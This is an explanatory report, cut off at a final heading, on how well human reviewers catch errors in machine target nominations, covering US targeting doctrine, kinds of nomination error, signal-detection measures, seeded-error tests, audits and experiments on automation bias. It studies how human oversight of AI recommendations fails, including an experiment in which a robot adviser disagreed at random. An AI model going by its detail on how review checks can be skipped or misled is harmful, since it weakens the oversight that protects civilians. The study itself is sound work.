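# Human reviewers' ability to detect errors in machine target nominations

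## What does a reviewer check when a machine nominates a target?

A target nomination is a proposal, made before anyone has approved a strike, that an armed force treat a person, place or object as a military target. For most of the last century, intelligence analysts wrote nominations themselves, using aerial photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Armed forces now also use decision-support systems, software that analyses this kind of data and recommends targets while a human formally decides. Press reports describe two Israeli systems used in Gaza: Lavender, which scores people, and the Gospel, which proposes buildings. The United States has the Maven Smart System. US officials have confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*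 (2026).

Armed forces rely on human reviewers to catch mistakes in machine target nominations. How often reviewers succeed depends partly on what they have to decide and what they can see when they decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only makes recommendations. The general targeting process, which the military designed for nominations from any source, therefore governs what US reviewers decide and see.

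### From sensor data to a strike order

Two US documents set out that process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives the doctrine for targeting as a whole, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives analysts detailed instructions. The second warns that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic harm to the United States and its allies. Aftergood (2016) drew attention to this warning in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

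Suppose software compares satellite images and flags a warehouse as a weapons store. A command, service or agency submits the warehouse for development as a target, and analysts open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information about the site. The first check follows soon afterwards, when the nomination goes through the independent quality-control review that each joint command must have. The reviewer checks whether the folder meets the required standard and is properly documented. If it doesn't pass, it goes back to its authors with detailed feedback. The warehouse becomes a "candidate target" once its folder passes.

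The next step is vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current. The command sends a request to the intelligence agencies, normally the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list nine things to examine, including the target's identification, location, function, description and significance, and the sourcing of the intelligence. For the warehouse, the agencies have to judge whether this is the right building, whether it stands at the stated coordinates, whether the enemy keeps weapons in it and what reports support this. Each agency then concurs, concurs with comments, disagrees or abstains. It has ten working days for a routine request and at most 48 hours for an expedited one. A vetting session should cover about 20 candidates.

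A commander may skip vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as "an optional process", meant for targets that the commander thinks carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses. They reason that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the riskiest cases. The commander may still strike a target after a vote against it. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* also treats vetting as optional. The 2016 instruction lets commanders skip vetting too, but advises against it and warns that skipping it may significantly increase their operational risk.

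There is a good practical reason to vet selectively, and software strengthens it, because a system that proposed a hundred targets a day would fill five vetting sessions. But selective vetting works only if somebody can tell beforehand which nominations are doubtful. If the database has listed a former barracks as a barracks for years, the mistake may not look doubtful to anyone.

Validation is a mandatory check that striking the target is lawful and permitted by orders and policy. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, decides whether the target meets the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commands may adapt the procedure to their timetable, as long as an authorised person still makes the decision. Validation largely takes the description of the target as given. The lawyer can say whether the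 force may attack a weapons store in that street, but relies on the intelligence to establish that the warehouse is one. Even when a commander forgoes vetting, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its object is not civilian, under a rule widely accepted as customary law, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains.

A valid target goes on a list from which commanders choose what to attack in a given period. (Doctrine also calls this choice "nomination", although the target has already been validated.) Planners match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The joint force commander approves, rejects or changes the resulting priority list, and tasking orders go out to the units. During execution, the force must check again whether the target is in the right place and whether attacking it still serves the objective. It must also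 obtain "positive identification", which means identifying the target from observed characteristics such as appearance or electronic signals.

All this describes deliberate targeting, which is for targets known in advance. When a target turns up during current operations, usually within the present 24-hour period, the force uses dynamic targeting, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It still includes positive identification, in the fix step, and validation, in the target step, but both happen faster. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can finish the early steps almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a much shorter approval process then.

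### What appears on the screen

Reviewers see a different kind of evidence for a building or a vehicle than for a person. Software that flags vehicles usually works from images or other sensor data, and it can draw a box around the object and label it. The reviewer can then check the label against what is in the box. A competent analyst has a fair chance of noticing when a bus is labeled "missile launcher". Buildings are harder to check because an image shows a roof and a yard better than it shows what people do indoors.

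Membership of an armed group can't be seen in a photograph, so software that ranks people infers it from records such as phone contacts, movements and shared addresses, and gives each person a score. The reviewer may see only the name and score, or may also get a file with the records that produced the score. Without those records, the reviewer has no evidence to check.

Armed forces publish little about what their reviewers actually see on screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical but plausible system that combines intercepted communications, satellite imagery and social media posts to give the analyst a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. This is much more than a score, but it is still the system's summary. The raw intelligence, such as the full recording of a call or the images the system passed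 over, may be in another database or above the reviewer's clearance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that reviewers under time pressure will find it difficult to verify such recommendations independently.

### How a nomination can be wrong

The simplest mistake is misidentification. An image classifier takes a water tanker for a missile transporter, or a system tracks a fighter's phone after he has given it to his cousin. A reviewer may catch the first error by looking at a sharp image. The reviewer can't catch the second from the score, because the software calculated it on the assumption that the fighter still had the phone, and would need a recent voice recording or a sighting of whoever carries it now.

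In a wrong-affiliation error, the system identifies a person correctly but misclassifies his role. For example, a shopkeeper might phone fighters every week because they buy from him. A fuller file can make this error harder to catch, because every call in it is real and each seems to confirm the system's score. The content of the calls might clear him, if the reviewer can access it and understands the language.

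Databases lag behind changes in how buildings are used. In the Minab strike of February 2026, a preliminary US inquiry reportedly found that target data still listed an Iranian girls' school as part of the naval base the building once belonged to, according to Just Security. A recent satellite image could have revealed the change, because the school had playgrounds and brightly painted walls. The image would have to postdate the conversion, so its date matters as much as its sharpness. Under US doctrine, each command limits the age of the intelligence behind its targets, and a target whose intelligence is older than that should leave the list until it passes vetting and validation again. Within that limit, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for fresh vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in the target's function, so a change that nobody notices does not prompt new vetting.

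A wrong location, which can come from a faulty map, puts the strike on the wrong building, such as the house next door. Just Security cites the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, in which planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. Laying the coordinates over a current image can reveal the mistake if the reviewer knows from another source what the right building looks like. If an analyst used the wrong coordinates to fetch the image, the image will match the coordinates even though both are for the wrong place. Certified specialists must produce the precise aimpoints in US target folders, which helps a weapon land where planners intend but doesn't establish that they chose the right building.

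Finally, everything about the target may be correct except the belief that no civilians are there. A family may live above a weapons store, for example, or may have moved in recently. Live video can show people in the yard but seldom people in bed, and the accuracy of a civilian harm estimate depends on assumptions about who is in the building at that hour. The vetting agencies vote on what the target is, without regard to concerns about engaging it, so reviewers at later steps have to catch this error. Civilians may also arrive after every reviewer has finished.

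### Evidence that comes from somewhere else

In all five classes, the reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on having information that the machine lacked or did not use. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and that a reviewer with separate evidence catches 80 of the 100. Twenty wrong nominations get through. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 errors come from an outdated database, and that the reviewer consults the same database. Those 50 look correct to the reviewer. If the reviewer still catches 80 per cent of the other 50, 60 wrong nominations get through.

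Adding reviewers who see the same screen has limited benefit. If each new reviewer catches 80 per cent of the remaining detectable errors, then the number of errors left after *n* reviewers is 50 + 50 × 0.2ⁿ. Two reviewers leave 52 and three leave about 50, and adding more can't bring the number below 50. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers' lapses are unrelated.

A second reviewer does not necessarily bring a second source of evidence. In US doctrine, the quality-control reviewer is independent of the people who wrote the folder, but reads the folder they wrote. Lawyers can face the same problem. Just Security argues that in the Minab case, a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the error. The vetting rules handle this better than the rest of the process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require an agency to abstain if it has no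 intelligence with which to check the target, even if it is a specialised agency, so that it does not endorse a target on someone else's evidence. This protection is incomplete because two agencies can hold separate reports that come from the same informant, and it does not apply if the commander skips vetting.

A decision-support system can also make one source look like several. If it draws a location, a network of contacts and a confidence level from the same phone records, the reviewer sees three items that agree because they share a source.

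### The reviewer's own errors, and the question put to the reviewer

A reviewer with good evidence can still review badly because of automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe users who watch the system and the task less closely, and who in severe cases prefer the system's recommendation to evidence that contradicts it. They distinguish commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when the reviewer approves the warehouse although the photograph shows crates of fruit. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a reviewer overlooks a clinic next door because the software did not mark it. They also give a civilian example, in which the British Post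 Office trusted a faulty accounting system and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement.

Reviewers can err in the opposite direction through algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of a machine's advice when following it would have given better results. A reviewer who has just seen the system make a foolish mistake may reject its next ten correct nominations. Anchoring is the influence of the first number or answer seen on later judgement. It can occur without any particular faith in machines. Someone who reads "90 per cent" before opening the file may settle on a higher probability than someone who opens the file first. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over time on a monitoring task. Given the same evidence, a reviewer may miss in the third hour what would have been obvious in the first.

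The reviewer's instructions also matter. Under ordinary approval, the reviewer decides whether a nomination may go forward, whereas an adversarial mandate makes the reviewer responsible for finding reasons it is wrong. US vetting lies between the two. Agencies must judge accuracy and may disagree, but the vote favours assent because only agencies that disagree must give reasons.

An adversarial mandate would shift that burden, but it would not by itself add any information to the screen. A reviewer told to find fault with a bare score can do little except distrust it. Such a reviewer might reject more wrong nominations simply by rejecting more nominations overall, including correct ones. That would reflect a lower criterion (the amount of doubt needed before a rejection) with no gain in sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong nominations from correct ones).

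## How can error detection be measured?

A force has to count what happens to correct nominations as well as wrong ones to tell a reviewer with better sensitivity from one who is just more willing to reject. There are four possible outcomes. The reviewer can reject a wrong nomination or pass it, and passing it may lead to a strike on the wrong person or place. The reviewer can also pass a correct nomination or reject it, and rejecting it means the force loses a legitimate target or has to develop it again.

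Two rates summarise these outcomes. The detection rate is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer passes the rest, so a reviewer who rejects 60 per cent of wrong nominations passes the other 40 per cent.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to hearing and vision, converts the two rates into a measure of the reviewer's ability to tell wrong nominations from correct ones and a measure of their readiness to reject. The theory assumes that each nomination leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong nominations raise more doubt on average, but some correct ones raise more doubt than some wrong ones, because a real weapons store can look odd and a school can look like a barracks. The reviewer rejects a nomination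 when the doubt exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-rejection rate, they are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average doubt that wrong nominations raise and the average doubt that correct ones raise. A d' of zero means the reviewer can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off is from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of doubt before rejecting a nomination, and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejection.

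Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people who check the output of AI systems. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applied it earlier in a military setting, where a human and an automated module each classify objects as legitimate targets or noise, with separate sensitivities and criteria. The signal in that model is a legitimate target, whereas here it is a wrong nomination, so the sign of c has the opposite meaning.

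Measuring the two separately matters because instructions can change one without changing the other. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors affected their willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. An adversarial mandate could similarly affect reviewers' willingness to reject nominations, but not their ability to tell incorrect nominations from correct ones.

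### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d' is about 1.5 and c is about +0.5. The reviewer approves 810 correct targets and 40 wrong ones, so 4.7 per cent of the 850 approved targets are wrong.

If the same reviewer, with the same evidence and d', becomes more willing to reject nominations and the false-rejection rate rises to 30 per cent, detection rises to about 84 per cent and c falls to about −0.24. Only 16 of 646 approved targets are then wrong, or 2.5 per cent. But the reviewer also rejects 270 correct nominations, up from 90, and so rejects more than seven extra correct nominations for each extra error caught.

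If better imagery instead lets the reviewer detect 84 per cent of errors while still falsely rejecting 10 per cent of correct nominations, d' rises to about 2.3, which is a real gain in sensitivity. As before, 16 errors get through, among 826 approved targets, but the force loses no more correct nominations than at the start. The table also includes two reviewers who don't look at the evidence.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations rejected (of 100) | Correct nominations rejected (of 900) | Targets approved | Wrong targets among those approved | d' |
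|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 60 | 90 | 850 | 40 (4.7%) | 1.5 |
| Same sensitivity, readier to reject | 84 | 270 | 646 | 16 (2.5%) | 1.5 |
| Better sensitivity | 84 | 90 | 826 | 16 (1.9%) | 2.3 |
| Rejects 15% at random | 15 | 135 | 850 | 85 (10%) | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |

Being readier to reject may still be the right policy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the rule for the best criterion, which is to reject when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong nomination as from a correct one. β* is the ratio of correct to wrong nominations, multiplied by the stakes of judging a correct nomination and divided by the stakes of judging a wrong one. In the example, with nine correct nominations for every wrong one, the original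 reviewer's choices are best if passing an error is about four times as bad as rejecting a correct nomination, and the readier reviewer's choices are best if it is about 13 times as bad. A commander has to decide how much worse passing an error is, because it can't be determined from the data.

The formula for d' also assumes that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and wrong nominations. If it doesn't, d' no longer measures sensitivity alone. Target review may well violate this assumption, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread particularly suspect. Some wrong nominations are obvious, such as a bus labelled "missile launcher", but reviewers can't detect an error in a database that they also consult. If half the errors are undetectable and a reviewer has a d' of 2.5 for the rest, the formula gives an overall d' of about 1.3 at a false-rejection rate of 10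 per cent and about 0.9 at 30 per cent. A researcher could mistake this drop for a loss of sensitivity, although the reviewer's ability to spot errors hasn't changed. One remedy is to have reviewers grade their doubt on a scale, say from one to six, and compute the two rates at each possible cut-off. The researcher can then check the assumption and compare reviewers over the whole range of criteria.

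### Agreement, approval and time

Armed forces can easily record how often reviewers agree with the machine, but they can learn little about error detection from that figure. When the machine only proposes targets, the agreement rate is the same as the approval rate. In the table, the original reviewer and the one who rejects at random both approve 85 per cent of nominations, but the original reviewer approves 40 errors and the random one approves 85. A high approval rate can mean that reviewers approve nominations without scrutiny, or that the machine is nearly always right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking as signal detection, finds that greater readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the human and can worsen them when it is less accurate. Nobody can say whether 85 per cent is too high without knowing how accurate the reviewer and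 the machine each are.

The share of correct decisions is also a poor measure of error detection. The reviewer who approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the original reviewer and 89 per cent for the more sensitive one.

The detection rate is misleading on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about the recommender's own checks. Detection stayed between 99 and 100 per cent throughout, but in the most susceptible model, false rejections rose from 58 to 96 per cent as the accounts became more detailed. Judged on detection alone, that model would have looked like an excellent reviewer, even though it was rejecting almost everything. The size of the effect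 may not carry over to people, but the same scoring problem arises with human reviewers.

Time per target can show that a check was impossible, since nobody can listen to a ten-minute recording in one minute, but it can't show that a check worked. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in an online experiment whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others explored the evidence without one. Participants with the AI took 28.9 seconds per decision on average and those without it took 48.5, but d' did not differ significantly. The recommendations did change the criterion, so that people accepted a theme on less evidence. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, so the study could have missed a modest difference in d', and word puzzles are very different from targeting.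 Still, measuring only time would have suggested a difference in detection that the experiment did not find, and would have missed the change in criterion.

### Why the truth is hard to establish in war

Calculating either rate requires knowing which nominations were wrong. In war, this knowledge, which researchers call ground truth, is scarce for both rejected and approved nominations.

If a reviewer rejects the warehouse, nobody strikes it and nobody has much reason to find out later whether it held weapons. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender who learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), doctors have known since at least the 1980s about a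 related problem called verification bias, which arises because only some patients get the definitive test.

Even a perfect record of every strike can leave a reviewer's detection rate highly uncertain. Suppose that a reviewer approved 850 targets and rejected 150. Investigators establish the truth about every approved target and find 40 errors, but know nothing about the rejections. If all 150 rejected targets were legitimate, the reviewer detected none of the errors. If all 150 were errors, the reviewer detected 150 out of 190, or 79 per cent.

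Armed forces don't have a perfect record of strikes either, partly because a bomb destroys much of the evidence about what was in a building. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010 that found damage assessments from aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. Video can't show what lies beneath a collapsed roof. Site visits would help, but they were rare in the later air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where the United States had few ground troops. Strike records also had gaps. One US operator told McNerney and colleagues that "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much".

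Civilian casualties are an imperfect sign of a wrong nomination. A correct strike on a weapons store can kill a family next door. If a strike hits the wrong warehouse and the building is empty, the error may never be discovered because there are no deaths to report.

The number of investigations depends heavily on who is available to investigate. In May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told senators that his command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in Iran, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). By then, the command had cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one. In August 2026, 15 cases from the 2025 campaign in Yemen were still under review. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), Cooper said the United States had no means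 to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, while the monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of civilian casualty incidents in Iran. The figure of one investigation in 13,629 munitions is therefore useless for estimating how often targets were wrong.

### Seeded errors

A tester can measure error detection with seeded errors, which are nominations the tester knows to be wrong and places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do much the same when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of baggage. Because the tester already knows the seeded nominations are wrong, nobody has to investigate a rejected target or search the ruins of a struck one to find out.

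Medical journals have tested how well their own reviewers detect errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, or about 30 per cent. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that the researchers had first removed the authors' names and other identifying features because the papers had already been published. The detection rate doesn't show how often the same reviewers objected to something that was sound.

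Testers also need the false-rejection rate, which is how often a reviewer rejects correct nominations. They can measure it by seeding nominations known to be correct, though these may be harder to find than wrong ones. Without them, the reviewer's overall rejection rate gives an upper limit, because a reviewer who is better than chance rejects correct nominations less often than nominations in general. For example, if a reviewer catches 60 per cent of seeded errors and rejects 15 per cent of everyday nominations, the false-rejection rate is at most 15 per cent and the sensitivity index d' is at least 1.3. This holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

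Planted errors may well not be representative of real ones. Testers can copy only the kinds of error they know about, and they tend to choose errors that a reviewer could in principle catch. For example, if half of 100 errors come from a database that the reviewer also consults, the reviewer may miss all of those and catch 80 per cent of the rest. A test whose planted errors all resemble the second group would then give a detection rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 40. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiment, where the evidence against each planted error was always on screen. Their results therefore don't show how well reviewers detect concealed errors. A fairer test would plant outdated files and misattributed phones in about the proportions that investigators have found in past mistakes, although those proportions are uncertain.

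Heavy seeding can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare (the low-prevalence effect). Adding 50 seeded errors to the 1,000 nominations raises the share of wrong ones from 10 to 14 per cent. Using few seeds, however, makes the estimate imprecise. A reviewer who catches 6 of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, and even 60 of 100 leaves a range of about 50 to 70 per cent. If the reviewer catches all ten, d' becomes infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of seeds, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

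Asking reviewers for their reasons also helps, because a reviewer can reject a planted error by luck, for example by rejecting a planted school because the photograph is blurred. Chen and colleagues found that 98 per cent of rejections of planted errors named the requirement that the recommendation violated.

The most serious practical objection is that a seeded nomination might reach a pilot. A force could list the seeded nominations in a separate register and remove them before validation, but that safeguard depends on people and software that can also fail. Using archived cases in a closed exercise avoids this danger, but reviewers then know that no strike will follow.

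### Later audits

In an audit, a second team examines past decisions with more time or better evidence. Its advantage over seeding is that the errors are real. In one case The New York Times took from Pentagon records, US forces struck a building in Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015 after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A military review later found that the object was a child.

Such reviews usually begin with a complaint or a suspicion, which makes them a poor sample. According to McNerney and colleagues, outside sources reported 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Military sources were better at spotting small incidents in the open or in vehicles than strikes on buildings, which tend to kill more people. A tally from military sources alone would therefore make errors about buildings look rarer than they are. *The Civilian Casualty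 Files* (Khan, 2021) describes a broader audit, in which journalists collectively analysed the Pentagon's assessments of more than 1,300 casualty reports and visited over 100 sites. Military officials admitted that they had not done such an analysis. The audit could reveal recurring failures, but it covered only reported strikes and no rejected nominations.

An audit to measure detection would draw cases at random from both the reviewer's approvals and the reviewer's rejections. If auditors re-examined 50 of 150 rejected nominations and found that 20 of the nominations were wrong, they would estimate that the reviewer had caught about 60 errors in all. They would need sources that the reviewer did not use, or they would repeat the reviewer's mistakes and count them as correct decisions. They should also not know what happened after the strike, since knowing about a disaster makes earlier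 warning signs look clearer than they were.

Comparing two methods of review requires less information than measuring either one. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that if cases are randomly assigned to the methods, the outcomes of approved cases are enough to identify the difference in performance. Suppose each method receives 1,000 nominations. The first approves 850 targets, including 40 errors, and the second approves 646, including 16 errors. Both should have started with about the same number of errors, so the second method stopped about 24 more. It also approved 630 correct targets, compared with 810 for the first, so it rejected about 180 more correct ones. The total number of errors remains unknown, so neither method's detection rate nor its d' can be calculated from this comparison. The comparison also requires knowing whether each approved target was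 correct, which investigators are more likely to find out before the strike than after it.

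## Do people accept wrong target identifications from a machine?

Researchers who invent an identification task know the right answers, so they can have a machine give wrong advice and count how many people accept it. Three recent papers do this with tasks that resemble target identification. A fourth tested Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real decision-support system, but it measured whether they approved strikes, not whether they caught errors. The results appear to conflict. In one paper, most people deferred to a robot whose advice was random, and in another, soldiers were warier of the machine than of human analysts.

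### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

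After most answers, an adviser offered its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This probably understates how often they did so when the adviser disagreed, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. The paper's main finding is that deference to the AI depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least background changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger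 effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These changes of answer, though, include switches from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, where guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little to lose by taking the advice. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring error detection. Among people who had done badly in practice, they looked at changes that either corrected an error or introduced one. The share that were corrections rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad, and not just more reluctant to take any.

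### Cadets and civilians

A follow-up study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the general public was a fair stand-in for military personnel on a task like this. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

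Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of their 516 easy rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent of their 1,592. The advice was right in about half of those rounds. The paper's adjusted model covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong, so its rates are higher, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to AI.

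The raw counts support this. Cadets switched to the machine's wrong answer 20 times, which is 3.9 per cent of 516 and 7.8 per cent of 258. Civilians did so 143 times, which is 9.0 per cent of 1,592 and 18.0 per cent of 796. The higher percentages are more useful for thinking about target review because they estimate how often a person follows the machine when it is wrong.

The 8.3 per cent figure understates how many errors a reviewer would miss, because it leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the machine before they received its advice. They kept their answer, so they don't count as showing automation bias, but a reviewer in the same position would let the error through. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they were equally accurate in the easy test rounds, they started out wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice. Adding the 20 cases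 in which a cadet switched gives 79 missed errors, and a detection rate of about 69 per cent rather than nearly 92 per cent.

The same assumption gives a better estimate of how often wrong advice changed people's minds, since it could only mislead those who started with the right answer. Cadets did so in about 199 rounds, and wrong advice changed their answer in roughly one in ten of these. Civilians got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, and on that basis wrong advice changed their correct answers about a third of the time. Both estimates are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and are an imperfect guide to the rounds that followed.

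### Did 45 per cent of the answers show aversion?

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

The counts don't support that reading. The paper codes a trial as aversion when the advice was right and the participant did not switch to it. The advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper codes 229 of those, or 89 per cent, as aversion. But the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, so they would usually have chosen the correct answer before hearing the right advice. The figure of 229 makes sense only if it includes trials in which cadets gave the correct answer, heard the machine confirm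 it and kept it, which is not aversion.

A corrected figure is around 6 per cent of all the AI trials, not 44. If cadets started out wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with right advice, and switched to the right answer in 29, then they turned down a correction about 30 times. That is comparable to the 20 times they accepted a wrong answer. These numbers could easily shift by ten or more, because chance decided how many rounds carried right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, describing their measure as a proxy that can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

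Their finding on automation bias is better supported, but it isn't clear that military training explains it. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, who had more experience of AI tools. The cadets were also much better at the task. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill too imprecisely for this to remove all of the difference. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they could tell the aircraft apart.

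Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians in this comparison hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life a tested system probably is more accurate. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to accuracy. A manufacturer's assurance could sway such reviewers just as easily, even if it were false.

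### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred to the machine far more often in a much harder task. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments framed as drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemy fighters and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were.

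A robot then gave its view. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. They did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

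The first experiment had 135 participants from a university sample. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications and 61.9 per cent of their decisions on whether to kill. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but only 53.8 per cent were right after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, which ran online with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

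The type of robot made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room influenced people no more than a projection of one. In the second, people deferred to a talkative humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a camera-equipped machine that showed its verdicts in a text box in 65.1 per cent. This matters for targeting because a decision-support system is much more like the machine with the text box.

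Participants had some idea of when they were wrong, but they still gave up many correct identifications when the robot disagreed. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. A rough calculation from the first experiment's reported averages suggests that, when the robot disagreed, participants abandoned about 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones. This assumes that first answers were equally accurate whether the robot went on to agree or disagree.

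Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. Since the robot was guessing, its advice deserved no weight, so the behaviour fits the definition of automation bias. But participants had no way to check the robot's record, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. If they had been right, deferring would have been sensible. If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and a person 72 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, the machine is right in about 78 per cent of their disagreements. Participants' mistake was to assume the robot was competent. One possible clue was that it disagreed with them half the time, more often than a good adviser would.

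### The same results as detection rates

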